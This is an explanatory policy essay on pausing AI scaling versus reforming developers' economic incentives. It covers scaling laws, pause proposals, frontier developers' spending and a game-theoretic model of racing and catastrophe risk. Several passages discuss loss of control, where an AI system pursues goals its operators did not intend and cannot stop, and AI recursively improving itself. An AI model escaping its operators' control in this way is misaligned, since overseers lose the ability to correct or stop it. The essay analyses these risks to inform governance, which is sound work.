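# Should AI Scaling Be Paused, or Its Economic Incentives Reformed?

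## What would be paused, and what would be reformed?

AI scaling means putting more computing power, data and money into an AI system to make it more capable. It accounts for much of the progress in AI since about 2020, and it costs so much that only a few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers and campaigners, and since 2026 some senior people at the developers themselves, want to halt, cap or slow scaling because they fear that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control them. Others think profit and rivalry drive scaling, and would rather change what a developer gains or loses by it. People on both sides use "pause" for quite different policies, which vary in what stops, for how long and on whose authority.

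### How scaling works

A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters. Training runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Model size, N, is the number of parameters, and data, D, is the number of tokens in the training text. Compute, C, is the total arithmetic that training takes, roughly 6 × N × D operations. A bigger model can represent subtler patterns, and more data gives it more patterns to learn, but increasing either requires more compute.

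Researchers score the result by its loss. They take text the model has not seen, look up the probability it gave to each token that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A perfect predictor would score zero, and a model that typically gives the right token a probability of 13.5 percent scores 2.0. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale.

A scaling law is an equation that links loss to size, data or compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along a smooth power law in each of the three quantities, provided that the other two were not the bottleneck. The exponents were small: 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. The last of these gives

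L = k × C^(−0.05)

where k is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 percent. The model that scored 2.0 now scores 1.78, and its typical probability for the right token rises from 13.5 to about 17 percent. The next tenfold increase takes 11 percent off what remains. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) turns the figure round: halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

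That is a terrible return in loss per dollar, but scaling laws predict loss, which is not what customers buy. By Forethought's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. Under the formula above, each increase should lower loss by roughly 19 percent, but users saw far larger differences than that suggests. Elsewhere the practical gains have been modest. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65 to about 75 percent. It added that the actual record was already higher because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

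The laws are also fits to data, and researchers have revised them. Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a little over three times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute on about a quarter of the data. A legal cap on the number of parameters would therefore have stopped Gopher and allowed the better model. Hoffmann and colleagues' equation also includes a minimum error that no amount of scaling removes, because text itself is unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text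 on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope changes from one experimental setting to another.

### Training compute, running compute and better methods

Developers have at least three ways to make a system more capable, and a rule on one leaves the others free.

Training compute is the arithmetic used to make the model. It now covers two stages: pretraining, the prediction exercise described above, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Running compute (engineers call it inference) is the arithmetic the finished model uses each time it answers. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, get better results by using more of it. Developers can, to some extent, trade one kind of compute for the other. The Chinchilla result implies that a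 given amount of training compute produces the lowest loss at about 20 tokens of data per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists models deliberately trained far above that ratio, because a small model with long training is cheap to run.

The third way is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Forethought cites estimates that training compute has risen about fourfold a year, while better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. If that rate held, a fixed cap on training compute would, after two years, allow models that would have needed nine times the cap when it was set. The rate might not hold, since researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, and a strict cap would allow fewer of them.

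AI models can improve considerably through changes that a rule doesn't measure, as OpenAI's have. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits reinforcement learning with much of the gap. Pretraining progress has since sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A rule written in 2024 to target the main source of progress, whether pretraining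 or reinforcement learning, would probably have targeted the wrong stage by 2026.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among reasoning models anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best such models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). On that estimate, a cap on pretraining loss would at most halve the pace of improvement. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies neatly to closed frontier developers. It also comes from a period without a cap, and under one, money would presumably move to the uncapped stages of development.

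### Four things a rule could stop

What a rule targets matters as much as the type of rule. It could stop research on scaling, large training runs, data centre construction, or deployment (the release and sale of finished models).

Pause proposals usually target large training runs, since few companies can afford them and each run is a distinct event. But *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs behind released models took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A pause limited to final runs would let all of that continue, and developers would end the pause with better methods. Pausing the research too would close this gap,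 but inspectors would have trouble distinguishing small AI experiments from ordinary computer science.

Data centres are large and hard to hide, but a ban on building them would fall mostly on users other than frontier developers. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, and that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Under a ban, frontier developers could still buy a larger share of existing chips.

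A halt on deployment would protect the public from a harmful product. It would do little about loss of control, where an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it, because that could begin inside the company that trained the model. It would also affect scaling indirectly, by cutting off sales that help pay for the next training run.

### Degrees of restraint

Proposals also differ in how hard they press. The table runs from the mildest to the most severe.

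| Degree | What happens | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional disapproval | Researchers shun groups that scale recklessly | A change of opinion in the field |
| Voluntary pledge | A developer promises to hold back | The developer's own decision |
| Pacing | Capabilities keep growing, but more slowly | Safety work catches up |
| Conditional limit | Developers stop at a stated level | They reach a stated safety milestone |
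| Fixed pause | Training of more capable models halts | A date |
| Open-ended ban | Training halts with no date set | A new political decision |

In practice the rows overlap. A conditional limit is a ban if nobody can reach its milestone, and a series of conditional limits that developers pass quickly amounts to pacing. Separately, the proposals differ in legal force. A pause in the strict sense is binding, but several of the best-known proposals rely on promises.

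OpenAI's chief scientist made one such proposal in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Under his plan for "common limits", each developer would commit not to cross a given level until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The limits would be conditional and voluntary, and their purpose would be to pace AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought a simple version of the limit would be good, though easier to game than they would like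 and weaker than other pacing proposals.

### Incentive reform

Incentive reform lets developers decide whether to scale but changes what they gain or lose by doing so. It is based on the idea of an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity. Suppose a dye factory saves $1 million a year by dumping untreated waste into a river, and a fishery downstream loses $3 million worth of fish. The factory's owner gains, but the two businesses together are $2 million worse off. A regulator could ban the dumping. Alternatively, a court could make the owner pay for the fish, or the state could tax each barrel of waste. Either would give the owner a financial reason to treat the waste.

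If a company sells an AI model that also helps criminals break into hospital computers, the company collects the revenue while the hospitals pay for the repairs. Liability would make the company pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance would replace an uncertain future bill with a premium due now, and a tax on compute would raise the price of scaling whether or not harm followed. Subsidies would make safety research or smaller models more profitable. Rules on ownership and competition would change who receives the profits and how much a company loses by coming second. Under any of these reforms, a developer that still expected to gain by scaling could go ahead, whereas a pause would forbid it.

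### How the debate began

Few people outside the field had reason to argue about scaling before 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model 117 times the size of its predecessor. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on that model, set out the view that intelligence may need little more than simple learning methods applied at sufficient scale. It pointed out that GPT-3 was cheap by the standards of government or military budgets, which meant that much larger models were affordable. It also predicted that the result would probably not set off an arms race.

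By 2022, people worried about catastrophic risk from AI were discussing how to slow its development. A post on their forums that year argued that the research community should frown on massive scaling with little regard for safety, and compared regulatory, technical and cultural ways to discourage it. Regulators could limit the size of models, withhold funding or restrict publication. Researchers could steer the field towards training methods that work well for small models and badly for large ones. If reckless groups became unpopular, new researchers would stay away, collaborators would drop out, and other laboratories would stop sharing their unwritten know-how with them.

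The author preferred cultural pressure to legislation, considering it cheaper, faster and much harder to evade. If a law capped the number of parameters, engineers could store each one at higher numerical precision and get more performance from the same number. If chips handled only small models well, someone might combine many small models. A community of experts would recognize these workarounds. The author admitted that disapproval might restrain only those who already cared, and dismissed a complete stop as unrealistic.

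A commenter objected that disapproval does not change the economic pressure. Google, Meta and OpenAI buy chips by the tens of thousands because customers want what large models can do, so the disapproval would have to extend to customers too. The author conceded that norms could not cancel this pressure but argued that they could still slow progress. If a tenth of researchers refused to work on the largest models, companies would have fewer people to build them, and if perhaps 20 percent of those at the major companies refused, that would be enough for a five-year delay, a figure the author called a wild guess. A sceptic replied that if one laboratory closed, the next would pick up its work, and that nothing short of a total freeze would delay the field by more than a couple of months. The disagreement is largely about how replaceable the researchers were, and nobody had data on that. The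 author did accept that changing the economic pressures mattered, and was interested in an early form of incentive reform, open-source projects that would make small models more profitable than massive ones.

The argument reached the public in March 2023 through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the six months, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check. The best-known call for a pause was also in part a call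 for incentive reform, since it sought liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

The threshold was vague, since nobody had defined "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested total training compute as a stand-in, and legislators later adopted this kind of measure. Other research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. The institute's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists and government experts prohibited certain experiments with recombinant DNA and wrote rules for the rest. The institute also acknowledged that the governance reforms in the letter would take longer than six months, which made the length of the pause seem rather arbitrary.

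When Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, also signed. The count eventually reached 31,810, after the institute removed some names that pranksters had added. Some critics complained that the letter focused on the wrong harms. The laboratories did not stop, and OpenAI went on to build GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and their successors.

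Support for the six-month pause was thin. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a debate some months later among people who all considered AI dangerous, reports that the organisers could find nobody to defend it. Many had signed to show support for some other position. Most of them expected companies to spend more than six months preparing for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not have delayed them. The participants preferred either a "surgical" pause, which developers would save for the moment just before AI becomes dangerous, a pause until a regulator was in place, or a total stop. When the Future of Life Institute returned to the subject in September 2025, its Statement on Superintelligence dropped the fixed term. The statement's 134,015 signatories asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that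 developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

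## Why do companies keep scaling when they say it is dangerous?

The developers that carried on after the 2023 letter have since scaled much further with investors' money. The sums are now so large that they limit a developer's choices, whatever its leaders think about the danger.

### What the race costs and earns

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion for the whole year, up from about $640 billion in their first estimates in January. Amazon plans to spend the most ($220 billion), followed by Google ($195 to $205 billion), Microsoft ($170 billion) and Meta ($135 to $145 billion). Microsoft cut its estimate by $5 billion in October only because suppliers delivered capacity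 late. These totals include spending on things other than AI, and on AI other than frontier models.

Spending has contributed more to scaling than better chips have. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that over the past decade, investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates account for most of the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. If spending stopped growing, better chips would still increase that compute by about 50 percent a year, and algorithmic progress would add further gains.

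Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the third-quarter figures. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and press reports. Three articles summarise them: *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) and *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅, 2026).

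| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.57 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Future compute it has agreed to pay for | $895 billion | about $750 billion |
| Latest valuation | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so investors paid about 22 times annual revenue for shares in a company that was losing money. OpenAI's investors paid about 25 times. Investors pay those prices only if they expect the business to become several times larger.

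Anthropic's compute commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at current rates, and OpenAI's equal about 15. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic largely cannot cancel its contracts. It therefore owes most of the money whether or not it trains another model, and only much higher revenue will cover the bill. Past scaling has thus created a reason to scale further. The pressure is not immediate, though. Each company reported about $130 billion in cash this autumn, before Anthropic raised another $81 billion in a share sale. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, so it could continue for about three years without new investors.

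Much of the compute goes to research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This is only a rough guide to training costs because it presumably also includes experiments, safety research and the company's own use of its models. Demand for compute was so strong that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter. That spending took it from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss just before the share sale.

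### The contest and the shared hazard

Anthropic's prospectus describes both a coming "age of miracles" and "existential risks to society" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not pace itself alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any further measures to apply across the industry. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research.

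Two forces can make developers race even if they all sincerely fear a catastrophe and are equally careful. Two other explanations may also be partly true. Cynics say the warnings are marketing, while a kinder explanation is that each developer thinks it is more careful than the others and so ought to stay in front.

One reason companies keep scaling is competition. A developer that reaches a given capability before its rivals wins customers from them, and investors then give it the money for the next round. The advantage comes only from being ahead, so if every developer reached that capability a month earlier, none would win customers from the others.

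The other is the hazard externality, in which a developer's speed raises the risk of catastrophe for others. If a catastrophe would ruin three equal companies, a company that makes one more likely by moving faster bears a third of the industry's expected loss and none of the public's, but keeps the whole benefit of its speed.

OpenAI's autumn is some evidence of the contest between AI companies. 虎嗅 reports that the company's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, when customers liked its new model, GPT-6, and that OpenAI expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. It has stayed near $50 billion since September. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November. Competition from Anthropic and Google probably explains more of this than the poor reception of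 GPT-6.2, which people close to the company blame. That model came out on 17 November, so it can't explain a flat October or the earlier trouble with investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the same way a quarter earlier, when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's looked better. Customers evidently switch quickly, which makes a lead valuable but short-lived.

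### A model with both forces

The company accounts cannot show how much of the speed comes from each force. Gan (2026) tries to separate these forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a mathematical model of three identical developers. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, the developer chooses a single share, x, for capability research over the whole period, and customers get the rest.

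The period lasts 18 months at a research share of 50 percent. Cutting the share to 25 percent adds only about four months. This is partly because research has diminishing returns, and partly because compute doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more compute when it reaches each later stage.

The danger in the model is a catastrophic failure or loss of control. The hazard is the rate per month at which this happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

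P = 1 − e^(−H)

An H of 1.39 therefore means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At full speed, half of the hazard comes from having dangerous models in use and grows with each month of exposure. The other half comes from training more capable models and grows with each gain in capability. A year of safety research cuts all later hazard from both sources to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

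Delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also leaves the world exposed to existing models for longer. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net fall in cumulative hazard, H, from one more month of delay. At a research share of 50 percent, V is 8.3 percent. If all three developers took a month longer, H would fall by about 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. V shrinks as the developers slow down, so later months of delay reduce the hazard less than early ones. If nobody learned anything from safety research, V would be negative at every speed, meaning that delay would only add danger.

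Each developer tries to maximise its payoff:

U = e^(−average H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first term is the chance that no developer causes a catastrophe, with H averaged over the three. The second is a discount for waiting. The third is what the developer is worth if it survives, including its chance at a prize for commercial leadership.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main case |
|---|---|---|
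| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| T | Months a developer takes to finish the takeoff period | 18 when all race |
| r | Monthly discount rate, the cost of waiting | 0.25 percent |
| B | Value of each surviving developer without the prize | The unit of measurement |
| Π | The prize | 3B |
| π | The prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
| p | A developer's chance of winning the prize | One third when all are level |
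| κ | Contest sensitivity, or how much a lead helps | 0.075 per month |

Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, or about 1.08. A year's lead multiplies them by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning. The prize is a strong incentive but far from winner-takes-all.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

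Suppose the three developers are level and one considers arriving a month earlier. It gains 0.25 percent, r, by waiting less. The lead also raises its chance of the prize by κ × p × (1 − p), which is 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. Since the prize is worth 3B, the improved odds are worth 0.05B. The developer's original stake was 2B (B for surviving, plus a one-third chance of 3B), so the lead adds 2.5 percent, or κ(N−1)π/N in symbols. Arriving a month sooner therefore gains the developer 2.75 percent in all.

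Against this it sets the extra risk. Its own models carry one Nth of the industry's hazard, so going a month faster costs it V/N. It will accept a month of delay only if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825. So a racing developer refuses any month of delay that would cut the industry's cumulative hazard by less than about 0.083.

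Suppose that a common rule sets the research share for all three developers. A month's delay then affects them all equally, so nobody's odds of winning the prize change, and the rule-maker counts the whole of V. Delay is worthwhile whenever V is at least r, or 0.25 percent. The racing hurdle is 8.25 percent, 33 times as high. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points of that, the hazard externality for 0.50 and the contest for 7.5.

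### Taking the forces away

Gan then removes each force in turn and works out how fast the developers would choose to go. The table below adds two durations, 37 and 20 months, calculated from the model's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows alone | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 69 months; rivals about 20 | 57% |
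| Hazard externality removed | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Contest removed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the externality means each developer counts all of the hazard its own research adds, instead of a third. When the contest is removed, the prize is awarded by lottery, regardless of arrival dates.

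The contest accounts for about 65 percent of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the contest and the externality can be removed. Removing the contest first takes away 63 points. Removing the externality first lowers the probability from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards takes away the last 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The order matters this much because the two forces multiply each other, so fixing either problem also weakens the other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every private reward for speed were three times as large, and the prize is the largest of those rewards.

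Lowering the probability to 6 percent requires a common rule that nearly bans capability research. The rule allows it only 0.06 percent of compute and stretches a period of a year and a half to nearly six years. If the rule can delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the probability falls only to 47 percent, which is the relevant figure when citing this model in favour of modest pacing.

The results also depend on how dangerous AI is to begin with. Gan reruns the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then brings the risk down to 3.8 percent, a gap of 21 points. Removing the contest before the externality closes 69 percent of that gap, and removing it afterward closes 20 percent. The average is 44 percent, so the externality becomes the larger force. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the externality are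 enough to push developers past the 50 percent research share, so the contest is no longer needed to explain the race. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these are not for a full-speed takeoff, which ought to be riskier. Still, if the danger is in that range, the externality is a bigger concern than the contest.

### Why nobody stops alone

Gan's formula also shows how restraint would affect a developer's own interests. The payoffs below are calculated from the formula and the paper's probabilities, in units of B. "Slow" means the common rule's pace. In the last row, the developer goes back to a 50 percent research share.

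| The developer | Its two rivals | Chance of no catastrophe | Chance it wins the prize | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Race | 25% | 33% | 0.48 |
| Slows | Race, a little less hard | 43% | 1% | 0.38 |
| Slows | Slow | 94% | 33% | 1.59 |
| Races | Slow | 61% | 96% | 2.24 |

Every developer would be more than three times better off under the common rule than in the race, even if it cared only about its own value. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a binding limit. But it loses about a fifth of its expected payoff if it slows down alone, and gains about 40 percent if it breaks a voluntary pledge that the others keep. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits rather well with what Anthropic has told its investors.

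A developer that stops alone lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement that the common rule would bring. About 14 of those 18 points come from that developer no longer adding its third of the hazard, and the other four come from its rivals slowing down. Milder restraint by one developer achieves a similar proportion of what the same restraint by all three would. If one developer cuts its research share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if the same limit applied to all three.

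The rivals might not ease off at all. Gan shows that when the race is nearly level, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is large relative to a developer's value without it, and by speeding up if the prize is small. The main case is exactly on the boundary between these two responses. Because the three developers are identical, the model also can't be used to test the argument that a careful company should stay in front to keep a careless one from taking its place. If the company that slows is the safest of the three, the other two account for more than two thirds of the hazard, and its slowdown would achieve less than the table suggests.

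### More safety work, more developers, more openness

Requiring developers to spend more on safety helps less than expected, because they race harder when the race is safer. If every developer had to give safety 25 percent of its compute instead of 5, racing developers would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The risk would fall to 53.6 percent, but with a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4.1 percent. Developers would respond the same way to better safety methods. If they learned 25 percent more from each month of safety research, the risk would drop from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but they would speed up and bring it back to 66. Over the range Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the safety accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026,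 which leaves each company free to choose its speed.

More competitors also make the race worse. As the number of developers rises from two to three to four, the hurdle rises from 5.0 to 8.3 to 10.6 percent, the research share from 11 to 50 to 95 percent, and the probability of catastrophe from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. With each addition, every developer has one more rival to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the shared hazard. These figures assume that the number of companies doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, the research share may fall as companies join, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one developer to five. This result conflicts with governments' normal preference for more competitors in a market.

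If every developer had to publish all its capability findings immediately, they would share a single frontier. None could get ahead, so none would spend money trying. Each developer's research would also advance the whole industry, so it would affect the shared hazard and the arrival date in proportion. Each developer would therefore stop where V equals r, as under a common rule, without anyone having to set a limit.

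That holds only if companies publish everything immediately. A company that publishes a few months late has a lead for those months, and secret research restores the reason to rush. Foreign rivals could also read everything that is published. The model leaves out criminals and terrorists who might use the findings, and for harms of that kind openness could easily do more damage than racing. Disclosing how much compute companies devote to safety would not be enough, because it doesn't stop any of them from getting ahead.

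### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has measured the quantities that drive these results. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations. The contest sensitivity, κ, has even less support, because Gan chose the value that makes racing developers pick a 50 percent research share. The contest's huge share of the hurdle therefore follows largely from assuming that developers race that fast. In the 25 percent case, the same procedure implies a κ of only about 0.01, at which a year's lead improves a developer's odds against a rival by only 12 percent. The two values cannot both describe the same market. Data on how customers and investors respond to a lead could help to choose between them, but OpenAI's bad autumn provides such data for only two companies over two quarters, which is far too little.

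Some of the conclusions hold when the inputs change. In every check where Gan changes one input at a time, removing the contest first closes 69 to 96 percent of the gap. If the takeoff period is shorter and κ stays the same, the race intensifies. With a period of 9 or 12 months, developers put all compute not reserved for safety into capability research. The forecasts Gan cites have medians of 9 to 18 months, so the main case is at the slow end of that range.

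Those extreme cases also show a weakness in the model, because spending 95 percent of compute on research and 5 percent on safety leaves none for customers. No company with hundreds of billions of dollars in bills would do that. The model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff period. Including it would give developers a reason to move compute out of research, but it would also reward them for having the best model every month, and it is unclear which effect is larger. The model also leaves out everyone outside the industry, since the common rule maximises only the developers' joint value. Counting the public's losses in a catastrophe would be a reason to go slower, and counting the public's gains from better AI would be a reason to go faster.

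Gan also summarises other economic models of the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Gan's model holds safety effort fixed and lets speed vary, so developers compromise safety by moving faster rather than by taking less care. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Gan reaches a similar conclusion about crowded markets using a model in which each new developer brings its own compute.

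Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful than Gan that high risk can restrain developers. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms may race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Gan's developers race even at a 75 percent risk of ruin, probably because they pick one speed for the whole period and cannot adjust to each other or to the growing danger. Real companies can adjust if they know what their rivals are doing, and Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. If they are right, better information about rivals would slow the race somewhat even without a binding rule.

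### Which reform acts on which force

Gan analyses a common rule and open publication, but not lawsuits, taxes or competition law. Linking those reforms to the two forces is an interpretation of the model, and the paper does not test that link.

Liability would address the hazard externality by making a developer pay for all the harm its own research caused, so it would count V instead of V/3. In the case with a 33 percent chance of catastrophe, its hurdle would fall from 8.25 to 2.75 percent. The effect could be larger, because "all the harm" in the model covers only the three developers' losses, and a court could add everyone else's. It could also be much smaller, because no company could pay for a catastrophe on this scale.

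A levy on the winner's profits would shrink the prize. A rule that made it easy for customers to change suppliers might reduce κ, the decisiveness of the contest, because arriving first would matter less. In the model, halving κ cuts the research share from 50 to 8 percent, stretches the takeoff period to 29 months and lowers the risk to 49 percent. A binding common rule with at most a year's delay has almost the same effect, giving a takeoff period of 30 months and a risk of 47 percent.

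It would have much more trouble knowing whether it had succeeded, because nobody can yet observe κ, whereas inspectors can at least try to check whether a training run has stopped. Easier switching might also backfire. Gan's model has a single prize at the end, but OpenAI and Anthropic seem to compete for customers again with each release. The easier it is for those customers to leave, the more a company loses by being a few months behind.

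## What is the case for a pause or a slower pace?

Slowing down helps the developers in Gan's model only because safety researchers use the extra months to learn something. The case for restraint in the real world depends on that too, along with several other claims. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to make their systems safe.
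2. People would use extra time to close that gap, or at least to narrow it.
3. A limit can bind enough of the developers who matter.
4. The gain in safety is worth more than the delay costs.

A limit can bind rivals only if it can be enforced, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what people would lose by waiting. The claims about capabilities and extra time are easier to test now than in 2023 because many events in 2026 provide evidence about them.

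People can favor restraint without relying on all four. Someone who believes nobody will ever control superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at almost everything) has no reason to seek extra time to study it. That belief supports a permanent ban, since a pause would only postpone the disaster.

### Are capabilities outrunning safety?

The main reason to expect AI capabilities to advance faster is that AI has begun to do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic's model was writing 80 percent of the company's production code. If the trend continues, an AI system might eventually design and train its successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.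 Anthropic thinks this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

Code is a poor measure of progress, though, because eight times as much code can come with a fairly modest gain in research speed. Suppose writing code takes half the time in a research project, and running experiments and deciding what to try next take the other half. If AI makes the coding eight times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes 0.5/8 + 0.5, or about 0.56, of the time it used to, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. The half-and-half split is only an illustration, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) now run experiments too.

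Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's figures imply that OpenAI's pretraining progress became about seven times faster after February 2026, although more compute may explain much of that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He can see internal data that outsiders can't, but the valuation of the company he runs depends on people believing him.

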